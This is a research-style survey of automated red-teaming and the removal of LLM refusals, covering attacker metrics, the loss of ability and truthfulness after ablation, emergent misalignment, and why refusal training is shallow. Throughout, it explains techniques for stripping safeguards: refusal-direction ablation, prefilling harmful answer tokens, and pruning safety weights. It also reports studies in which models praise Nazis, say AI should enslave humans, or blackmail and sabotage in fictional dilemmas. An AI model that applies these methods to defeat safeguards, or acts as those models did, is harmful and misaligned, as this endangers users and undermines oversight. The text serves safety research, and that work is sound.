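Success rate is an incomplete measure of a red-teamer. An attacker that exploits one weakness a thousand times has a high success rate but reveals only one problem. An attack that no real user would write may matter little for a product's everyday safety, and one that depends on access no real attacker would have can mislead the developer. OpenAI therefore gave *GPT-Red* no reward for attacks that broke the scenario's rules, for example by editing something a real attacker could not reach.

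In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) turned some of these concerns into measurements. They asked an attacker for prompts in 14 categories of harm instead of giving it a fixed list of behaviours. Coverage is the share of categories in which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed. Diversity is the number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over the categories.

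Their third measure, fidelity, asks how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. It uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on real user prompts and calculated

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{perplexity of real prompts}}{\text{perplexity of the attacker's prompts}},$$

averaged over the categories. A score of 1 would mean that the attacks were as predictable as ordinary prompts. This is only a rough guide to realism, because a prompt can use ordinary wording and still ask for something no user would want.

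The attacker was Gemma 3 27B, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attacker | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered towards users' wording | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained for success only | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success, variety and realism | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

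Without training the attacker, Hu and colleagues could make its attacks more varied or more realistic only if fewer succeeded. Training it for success alone more than doubled the success rate but made the attacks less varied and less realistic. Training it for success, variety and realism together improved all three over the untrained attacker, though the success rate was about eight points lower than with training for success alone.

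Other studies also found that variety has to be an explicit aim. In NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained models. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. Guo and colleagues had more success with such a reward. Against GPT-4o, their attacker scored 0.99 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.73 for PAIR.

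Variety also helps an attacker stay useful after the developer responds to its findings. Hu and colleagues twice trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked, and retrained the attacker against the improved target each time. The attacker's success rate fell from 48% to 39%, but its successful attacks still covered more than 300 topics per category. In a parallel test, an untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21% to 14%, and its attacks became less varied.

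Hu and colleagues did not remove the refusals from Gemma 3, an ordinary safety-trained model. In a separate test on HarmBench, they had it write 1,000 prompts for each behaviour, tried them on two smaller models, and sent the 30 best to the target. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5. Even frequent refusals matter little when a model can write thousands of prompts, as long as it does not refuse the same behaviours every time.

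Both Halloran and Panfilov et al. compared attackers by success rate, so their results do not show whether removing refusals makes attacks more varied or more realistic. Removing refusals could increase variety if the model covers subjects it used to avoid, or reduce it if fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples makes the model keep returning to them.

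## What else changes in a model when its refusals are removed?

Removing a model's refusals leaves most of its general knowledge intact, but it can change the model's mathematical ability, its truthfulness and its leanings on questions it never refused. These changes vary so much between models, and between edits of the same model, that a red team cannot assume a modified model differs from the original only in its refusals.

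### Losses on ordinary tests

Arditi and colleagues found average losses of under 1% on general tests after ablation, and later work partly supports this. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) applied three ablation programs to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the nine edited models with the originals. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by at most 1.6 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, seven of the nine edited models stayed within about 1.5 points of the original, a difference that could be chance. Of the other two, one lost 4.5 points and one fell from 70.9% to 52.1%.

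Mathematics is a sensitive test because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. If a model's accuracy per step falls from 95% to 90%, the share of five-step problems it solves falls from about 77% to 59%, while the share of one-step problems it solves falls by only five points.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside models. The evidence for this is weak, because the other two programs left the most affected model's score at 72.4% and 70.5%. Those programs may have removed fewer refusals, but Young counted the remaining refusals for only one program. Each result also comes from a single run.

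The models that are damaged most when their refusals are removed can also be the ones that keep refusing most often. Young used one program to edit eight models and measured how far the edit shifted each model's prediction of the first token of its reply to harmless prompts. Models with larger shifts also refused more of the harmful requests after the edit, with a correlation of 0.87. A red team can therefore end up with a damaged model that still refuses. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests that the damage may occur because removing the refusal direction also removes part of the average activation on harmless requests. Marshall and colleagues' correction restores that part.

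Removing refusals seems to reduce truthfulness more consistently than knowledge. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that ablation changed three general scores by at most one point but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points. Arditi and colleagues had found smaller drops on TruthfulQA in all 13 of their models. These drops may occur because a model often has to push back on a question built on a misconception to answer it well, which is similar to refusing.

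Removing refusals can also make a model's summaries of harmful text more faithful. In the court study, the original model left out or softened unpleasant material in 12.3% of its summaries, sometimes omitting crucial details of the offence. After ablation, the rate was 3.7%.

### The jailbreak tax

A model can also lose ability when a prompt gets past its refusals without changing its weights. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Answers to real harmful requests are hard to grade, since it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. The researchers therefore made models refuse questions with known answers, including GSM8K math problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They made the Llama 3.1 models refuse by using a system prompt or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the math problems to be about bombs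 and other harmful subjects, so that its existing safety training would make it refuse.

They then tried eight jailbreaks. If $U_{\text{base}}$ is the share of questions the model got right before it learned to refuse them, and $U_{\text{jail}}$ is the share it gets right among those it answers under the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{U_{\text{base}}-U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}.$$

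Suppose a model originally gets 90% of its sums right. Under a jailbreak it never refuses, but only 9% of its answers are right. The jailbreak tax is 90%, because the model has lost 90% of its original accuracy.

The jailbreaks in the experiments reduced the models' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it only slightly, while PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the prompt, reduced it the most. Because the least damaging jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, Nikolić and colleagues conclude that learning to refuse had done little harm to the models' abilities and that the jailbreaks caused the losses.

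The eight methods included fine-tuning but not ablation, so the 92% figure can't be applied to abliterated models. Applying the same formula to Young's mathematics scores gives a tax of 27% in the worst case, 10% in the next worst and under 3% in the other seven.

Lost accuracy matters to red teams because most attack success rates include harmful-looking answers whether or not they are correct. A target model that complies with every request but gets most answers wrong is less dangerous than its score suggests. Similarly, an attacker model can write attacks on request that do not work.

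### Willingness without competence

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested willingness and ability separately in three sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder. They asked each model to rewrite safe Python code so that it contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. Developers can use such samples to train programs that detect the flaw. Three code analysers checked the output, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the analysers flagged.

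| Model size | Refusals before ablation | Flaw inserted after ablation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% on one set of code, 73% on another | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

Ablation cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at every model size. The smallest model had already complied before ablation and still did the task poorly afterward. The largest was capable of the task but had refused every time before ablation. More than 93% of the output was still valid code. However, Carleo and colleagues rejected and redid any edit that failed a check on the model's fluency, so their results do not show how often ablation damages a model.

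In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) found a much worse trade-off. They gave three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 30 legitimate security tasks and 10 unrelated harmful requests. Removing one refusal direction while the models ran raised their average security score from 0.46 to 0.50, but it also raised their rate of unsafe compliance with the harmful requests from 0.10 to 0.47.

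The original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so ablation had few refusals to remove. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals to 11%, but so did removing a random direction, which left unsafe compliance at 0.10. The small increase in willingness to do legitimate work was therefore not specific to the refusal direction, but the rise in unsafe compliance probably was.

The experiment used small models, few prompts and simple scoring rules. In a pilot with a subset of the prompts, ablation lowered the security scores of all three models, so even the direction of its effect on skill is uncertain. Unsafe compliance rose in both the pilot and the full experiment.

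Fine-tuning on security tasks worked far better, raising the average score to 0.87 with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to give the kind of answer the scoring rules rewarded. On four code-repair tasks that David and Gervais checked by running the code, fine-tuning raised the number passed from one to two.

Some abliterated models clearly outperform their originals. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemma model with an abliterated descendant at repairing flawed Java programs. The original's patches compiled 9.0% of the time and the descendant's 32.8%. Part of the difference is willingness, since only 29.9% of the original's patches were usable, compared with 67.8% of the descendant's. But among the usable patches, 30% of the original's compiled and 48% of the descendant's did, so the descendant's patches were also better,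 although a patch that compiles may still leave the flaw in place.

The loss of refusals may not explain such gains. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* reports that a less restricted version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of security runs, versus 0.7% for the original. The less restricted Gemma 4 versions also did better at ordinary coding, where refusals should hardly matter. The study found no such advantage for Qwen 2.5 Coder and worse results for an abliterated Llama 3.1. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also found worse results in an exploratory comparison at DeepSeek's highest effort setting, where the abliterated version solved 14 of 78 web tasks and the original solved 22.

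Weak attacks mislead a red team more than refusals do because they are harder to spot. An attacker that never refuses but breaks the target only 3% of the time has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. With a 10% success rate, that chance would be 88%. The weaker attacker's log would contain twenty complete attempts and no refusals, and the target would look much safer than it is.

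### Refusals that survive in some subjects

A modified model may also cover some kinds of harm and not others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to make their own refusals less likely in one subject, then measured refusals in seven. The table gives some results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Subject of the test requests | Original | After training on cybersecurity | After training on general safety |
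|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Religious bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxic text about women | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |

Training on general safety removed most refusals about cybersecurity and religious bias but almost none about toxic text. The pattern was similar in a Qwen model, except that refusals of toxic text fell further, to 71%. Subjects that the original model represented similarly tended to lose their refusals together. Mushtaq and colleagues could reverse many, but not all, of the unintended losses by adding refusals from the affected subjects to the training.

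*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports more precise control, changing security refusals while leaving other ethical limits in place. That is an advantage for a company building a security tool, but it would be a defect for a red team testing a chatbot across the whole range of harms.

Such a team might use the Mistral model trained on cybersecurity. If the model treats requests for attacks as it treats direct requests, it will write almost all the requested attacks about hacking and almost none about women. A target with a serious weakness to toxic prompts would then do well on the test, and an average over all subjects would hide the gap. Assuming that the model treats both kinds of request alike may be too pessimistic, since Halloran's Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all direct requests and still wrote attacks. But a red team can check this only by counting attempts and successes separately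 for each subject.

### Optimism, agreement and bias

Ablation can change a model's answers even on tasks that it never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with the original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. All four received identical briefings on 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall, making 21,600 predictions in total. Neither original model ever refused, so removing only the refusals should not have changed the predictions.

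The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. None of the four models showed any skill at prediction, so better knowledge does not explain the optimism. Both abliterated models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decision, although Fafuła chose the list of these words only after collecting the data.

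Stated confidence moved in opposite directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The geometry of ablation allows for this. Suppose a model represents confidence along a direction $\hat{\mathbf f}$ of length one. Removing the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf r}$ from an activation $\mathbf x$ changes its component along $\hat{\mathbf f}$ by

$$-(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\mathbf x)(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\hat{\mathbf f}).$$

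Suppose a harmless request has a component of 1.4 along the refusal direction. If the refusal and confidence directions have an overlap $\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\hat{\mathbf f}$ of 0.3, ablation lowers the confidence component by 0.42. With an overlap of −0.3, it raises that component by the same amount. The same edit could therefore make one model more confident and another less so. Fafuła proposes measuring such overlaps but did not measure them, so this remains a possible explanation.

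The study covers one task, in Polish, and abliterated models from one producer, whose exact method is not public. It also does not compare ablation with an equally large edit in a random direction, a control that mattered in David and Gervais's results. In an early run, an outdated template supplied with the abliterated Gemma model garbled the model's instructions, and Fafuła had to discard the data and start again. A red team that downloads a modified model could easily mistake such a fault for an effect of ablation.

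Biases that a model expresses without refusing can survive ablation. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) examines answers about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two models with their abliterated versions, using opposing pairs of statements in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese.

The original Qwen3.8 Flash Next refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the abliterated version refused none. Its other answers also moved away from the Chinese government's position. It still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 77% in Traditional characters, 98% in Simplified characters and 80% in English. A four-sentence system prompt shifted its answers on Taiwan's status much further than ablation had.

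NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt hardly changed its overall position, but it became more likely to say yes to questions favouring either side. Asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, it said yes with a probability of 22% before ablation and 51% after. For one wording of the question whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the probability of a yes rose from 42% to 60%. Fafuła's results might also reflect a general shift towards agreement or positivity, as the paper acknowledges.

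A tendency to say yes would distort the results of a model used as a judge. Suppose a judge is asked whether each of a target's answers is harmful, and 5% truly are. If it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will report a rate of about 9%. If ablation raises the share it catches to 95% and the share it wrongly flags to 15%, the reported rate becomes 19%, and the target looks twice as weak. If the judge were instead asked whether each answer is safe, the same tendency would make the target look stronger. Ko did not test judges of attacks, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Asking the question both ways would help reveal it.

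### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as misaligned behaviour outside the subjects of the training data, and excludes test questions on those subjects.

The best-known case of narrow training causing broad misalignment is from Betley, Warncke and colleagues' *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that carried no warning. On a set of ordinary questions chosen for the test, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.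 *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the same kind of training reduced alignment in four model families, including Qwen3.5.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, perhaps for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code, since giving a flawed program to someone who asked for a working one implies malice.

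In the same study, models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misalignment seen in models trained on insecure code. The insecure-code models still refused most explicit harmful requests. Losing refusals and becoming broadly misaligned are therefore different changes. Mushtaq and colleagues use "emergent misalignment" more narrowly, to mean the loss of refusals in subjects the training did not cover.

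None of this work shows that ablation causes emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues did not test ablation, and the studies above measured ability, optimism and bias, but not malice. A small edit can cause emergent misalignment, as other researchers have shown with a fine-tune that changes a matrix's output along a single direction. But ablation gives the model no examples of malicious behaviour, and the closest case that Betley and colleagues tested, fine-tuning a model not to refuse, did not produce the effect. An abliterated model that someone has trained further on unknown data could be much worse.

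Red teams that fine-tune their own attack models have more reason to worry. Betley and colleagues say this practice could cause broader misalignment, and they cite evidence that narrow harmful training affects helpful-only models more strongly than safety-trained ones. Their control experiments suggest the risk is lower when the training examples make clear that a tester asked for the attacks.

A few ordinary questions may not reveal misalignment. The models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a code-like format, and some seemed normal until then. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment carried over more strongly to similar tasks than to similar subjects. A fine-tuned attacker might therefore pass a conversational check but misbehave in the fixed format of an automated loop, so the check should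 also use that format.

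## How shallow is refusal training?

Refusal training is shallow in several senses, at least in the older models that researchers have examined most closely. It mainly changes how an answer begins, and it leaves harmful abilities in place. But the models also recognise harmful requests, and can still do so after they stop refusing. Anyone who has a model's weights can change almost any of its behaviour, so how easily refusals can be removed is weaker evidence of shallowness than it seems.

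The word "shallow" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

| Where training might be shallow | What that would mean | Models in the main studies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Training changes little beyond the first few tokens | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B |
| The weights | Refusal depends on a small share of them | Llama 2 7B and 13B |
| The mechanism | Training bypasses a harmful ability without erasing it | GPT-2 Medium, small synthetic models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
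| Understanding | The model refuses without recognising harm | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2 |

None of these models is recent. Hossain and colleagues' tests show that refusals are still easy to remove from newer models, but the tests did not examine why.

### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that refusal training acts mostly on the start of an answer. They offer this as an explanation for experiments Qi led in 2023, in which ten examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

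The researchers started from the observation that refusals tend to begin with the same words. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama 2 7B chat model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no refusal training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once started, usually continues. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely.

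To find out whether real safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues gave the chat and base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. If $p_k(v)$ is the probability that the chat model gives to token $v$ at position $k$, and $q_k(v)$ is the base model's, the difference between them is

$$D_k=\sum_v p_k(v)\,\log\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose that at the first token the base model gives a refusal a 10% probability and the chat model gives it 98%. If we group all other outcomes together, the divergence is about 2.16. If at a later token one model gives the most likely word 60% and the other gives it 65%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

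In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, each chat model predicted the rest much as its base model would have.

Training can make a whole harmful answer improbable just by making its first token improbable, even if the model would be likely to produce the rest once the answer had begun. A model trained this way is safe only as long as its answers begin in the usual way. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens supplied, the rate was 57.0%. The other 43% of those answers did not get the judge's top score for harm, so the later part of the answer still had some protection.

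The researchers blame the way developers train models to refuse. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then decline halfway through. Preference tuning scores answers the model writes itself, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, hardly any half-finished harmful answers are left to penalise.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the opening tokens.

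Their remedy was to train the model to refuse even after it had started a harmful answer. Each of 256 examples paired a harmful request with a refusal, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also included ordinary requests paired with answers the model had given before this training.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
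|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised nonsense string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with altered settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as useful as before, though its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance improved most against the attack that most resembled the new training examples, and the nonsense strings still worked half as often as before. Making refusal deeper in the answer did not secure the model against someone who could change its weights, because fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed refusals, although in several cases it removed fewer.

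A second experiment gives more direct evidence that refusals depend on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples again, but added a penalty for changing its predictions that was much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. The rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use such a penalty, but someone training a downloaded model can leave it out.

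Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from common training methods and is not inherent in refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed unsafe text at each token position. Staged training produced about three times as much total suppression as standard preference tuning. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

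### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama 2 that refusal needs and other tasks do not. (This Wei is not the Wei who wrote *Jailbroken*.) They gave each weight a score for its importance to a set of example answers,

$$I(w)=\left|\,w\times\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\right|,$$

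where $L$ is the model's error in predicting those answers. The score estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 whose error changes at a rate of 0.2 gets a score of 0.1.

In one study, researchers scored each of a model's weights twice, once for its importance to refusing harmful requests and once for its importance to answering ordinary ones. They then set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Zeroing fewer than 3% of the model's weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. A related method, which removes directions from a matrix's output instead of single weights, needed to remove about 2.5% of the available directions.

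The researchers describe the model's usefulness as largely unaffected, which is true of some of their results but not necessarily all. The original 7B model averaged 0.58 across six multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests have two options and the other three mostly have four. In the experiment on single weights, the researchers accepted any edited model that scored above 0.5, and a model at that threshold would have lost nearly two fifths of its advantage over guessing. One edit of the other kind left the score at 0.58 while the model answered 71% of plain harmful requests. The test of success was also crude, since it used 100 requests and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, including nonsense.

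Refusal depends on more than 3% of the weights, because the 3% figure excludes weights that also matter for ordinary answers. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including the shared ones, the average score fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. The most important weights for refusal are therefore also important for everything else, which makes sense, because a model has to interpret a request before it can decline it.

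Freezing those weights did little to protect refusal from training on 100 harmless examples, which suggests that refusal does not depend on them alone. The attack success rate reached 94% without freezing and 89% when the researchers froze the two thirds of the weights that ranked highest for safety. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes past the original mechanism. The sparseness of the safety weights may help explain why ablation works, but it explains less about fine-tuning.

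The study also doesn't compare refusal with other trained behaviours, so the 3% figure doesn't show that refusal is unusually sparse. Perhaps 3% of the weights would also be enough to remove a model's politeness or its habit of writing in lists.

### Abilities that training leaves in place

A model could avoid harmful output because it has lost the ability to produce it, or because something stops it from using that ability. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium, a small and by then very old model, still had the ability but was stopped from using it. They studied toxic language, not refusal, but they trained the model with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that developers also use to teach refusals.

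Part of each layer in a language model works like a long list of paired vectors. The first vector in a pair, the key, determines how strongly the current activation switches the pair on. The layer then adds the second vector, the value, to the activation in proportion. With keys $\mathbf k_i$, values $\mathbf v_i$ and an activation $\mathbf x$, the layer adds

$$\sum_i \sigma(\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf k_i)\,\mathbf v_i,$$

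where $\sigma$ is a function that turns most negative scores into roughly zero. Lee and colleagues found values that made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations made its output less toxic, which confirmed that the vectors affected the output.

They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic values remained almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

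Many tiny changes had added up to a small shift in the activations that kept the toxic pairs from switching on. Suppose a toxic pair has the key (1, 2) and the activation is (0.4, 0.1). The score is 0.6, so the pair is on. If training shifts the activation by (−0.2, −0.3) to (0.2, −0.2), the score falls to −0.2 and the pair is off. The pair's value has not changed, and anything that moves the activation back will switch the pair on again. Lee and colleagues used this to restore the toxic behaviour.

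In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about refusal. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with something to perform it on. Neither part was unsafe by itself, but some combinations were. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The models learned to answer unsafe combinations with a blank token.

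The researchers compared three ways of teaching this: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and unlearning, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. All three made small changes that sent unsafe inputs towards the null space of a weight matrix, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. The matrix therefore blocked most of the information about unsafe requests, while safe requests passed as before. Even unlearning worked this way, although its name suggests that it erases something.

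Jailbreaks succeeded in this setting because they produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the learned change had little effect on them. Jain and colleagues ran similar checks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B where they could, but the most controlled evidence comes from the artificial language.

Results from larger models also suggest that abilities survive refusal training. OpenAI's gpt-oss kept its scores on science tests after training removed its refusals, and Nikolić and colleagues' least damaging jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the accuracy that refusals had hidden. But leaving an ability in place is not always a flaw in refusal training. A model with no knowledge of explosives could not explain their history or help someone store chemicals safely. Refusal training is supposed to make a model decline some uses of its knowledge while allowing others, so the model has to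 keep that knowledge.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Refusals in Qwen 2.5 1.5B depend partly on alarming words, but the model also represents whether a request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separated harm from vocabulary, using four groups of 120 requests. The model refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained any of the listed trigger words. It also refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so wording affected refusals too. But an internal measure of harmfulness was 0.23 for those requests, compared with 0.98 for harmful requests without trigger words, which means the model refused some requests that it represented as harmless.

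Zhao, Huang and colleagues found this separation in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after markers that the chat format adds. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they included harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

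At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by the model's response, and the same request resembled harmless ones that the model had answered. This pattern could mean that the model had changed its assessment of the request between the two points, so the researchers designed another experiment to test that.

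The researchers computed a harmfulness direction by averaging the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of each request. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction did. The researchers then followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Since "No" also resembles a refusal, the refusal direction may just have favoured negative words, so the unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model still assessed the request as harmless. The experiment does show that the two directions have different effects.

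The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, so a model can comply with a request that it internally represents as harmful. A classifier built on this signal in Qwen 2 detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model made for such checks, detected 17.8%.

This makes refusal training look shallow compared with what the model had already learned, since Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In their longer summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers add that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. They suggest this could explain why removing refusals in one subject can remove them in others, as Mushtaq and colleagues observed.

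Some attacks weaken the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026) compared how three attacks affected the refusal and harmfulness signals while the model was reading the prompt. A well-known role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts from PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, and a method that disguises requests as code lowered both. With the role-play and PAIR prompts, both signals returned strongly once the model was writing its answer, but by then it was too late to change the response.

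*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the internal signs of harm grew clearer as a harmful answer went on. They were hard to find in the answer itself, but much easier when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model was less likely to stop once a harmful answer was under way, but it may still have detected the harm.

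### From easy removal to shallowness

The ease of removing refusals is evidence that safety training is superficial only if removing them takes fewer resources, or does less damage to everything else the model does, than removing comparable behaviours that developers trained into the same model. Red-teaming reports and news stories often treat the ease alone as proof, but someone who can edit a model's weights can also make it speak only French or give wrong answers to sums.

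Being able to remove refusals with little data is only weak evidence that refusal training is shallow, because small datasets can also strengthen refusals and change other habits. Ten examples can undo many refusals, but in Qi and colleagues' study 256 examples were enough to strengthen them considerably. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on an ordinary database task, its score for matching the expected queries rose from 14.9 to 99.1, probably in large part because it learned the expected format. The same training raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.5% to 15.4%.

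Refusal may not be the only behavior that training changes mainly in the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that chat models differ less from their base versions as an answer goes on, even when safety is not involved. Shallowness would then be a general feature of how developers turn base models into assistants, and it would matter most for refusal.

Ablation's selectivity is better evidence that refusal training is shallow, since ablation often removes most refusals with little other loss. Wang and colleagues' results come close to a fair comparison with another behaviour. One dimension controlled safety refusals, but even five did not reliably control refusals that came from an instruction to decline everything. Safety refusals therefore seem unusually simple to control, although following an instruction differs from a habit learned in training.

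A better experiment would train one model to refuse harmful requests and to follow an unrelated rule, such as never recommending a brand, with similar amounts of data for each. Researchers would then try to remove each behaviour with the same methods and budget, and measure what else changed. None of the studies above did this. They support the claim that refusal is easy to remove selectively, but not the claim that it is much shallower than everything else a model learns in post-training.

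### What refusals say about values

A model's refusals can change separately from its other values. Some of the models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned lost their refusals but kept their other values, while others still refused reliably but behaved badly in other ways.

The more general worry is that training produces good behaviour only in situations like those it covered. To study this at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data. They measured how often each version pursued its goal in fictional dilemmas by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

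| Further training | Amount of data | Unethical choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
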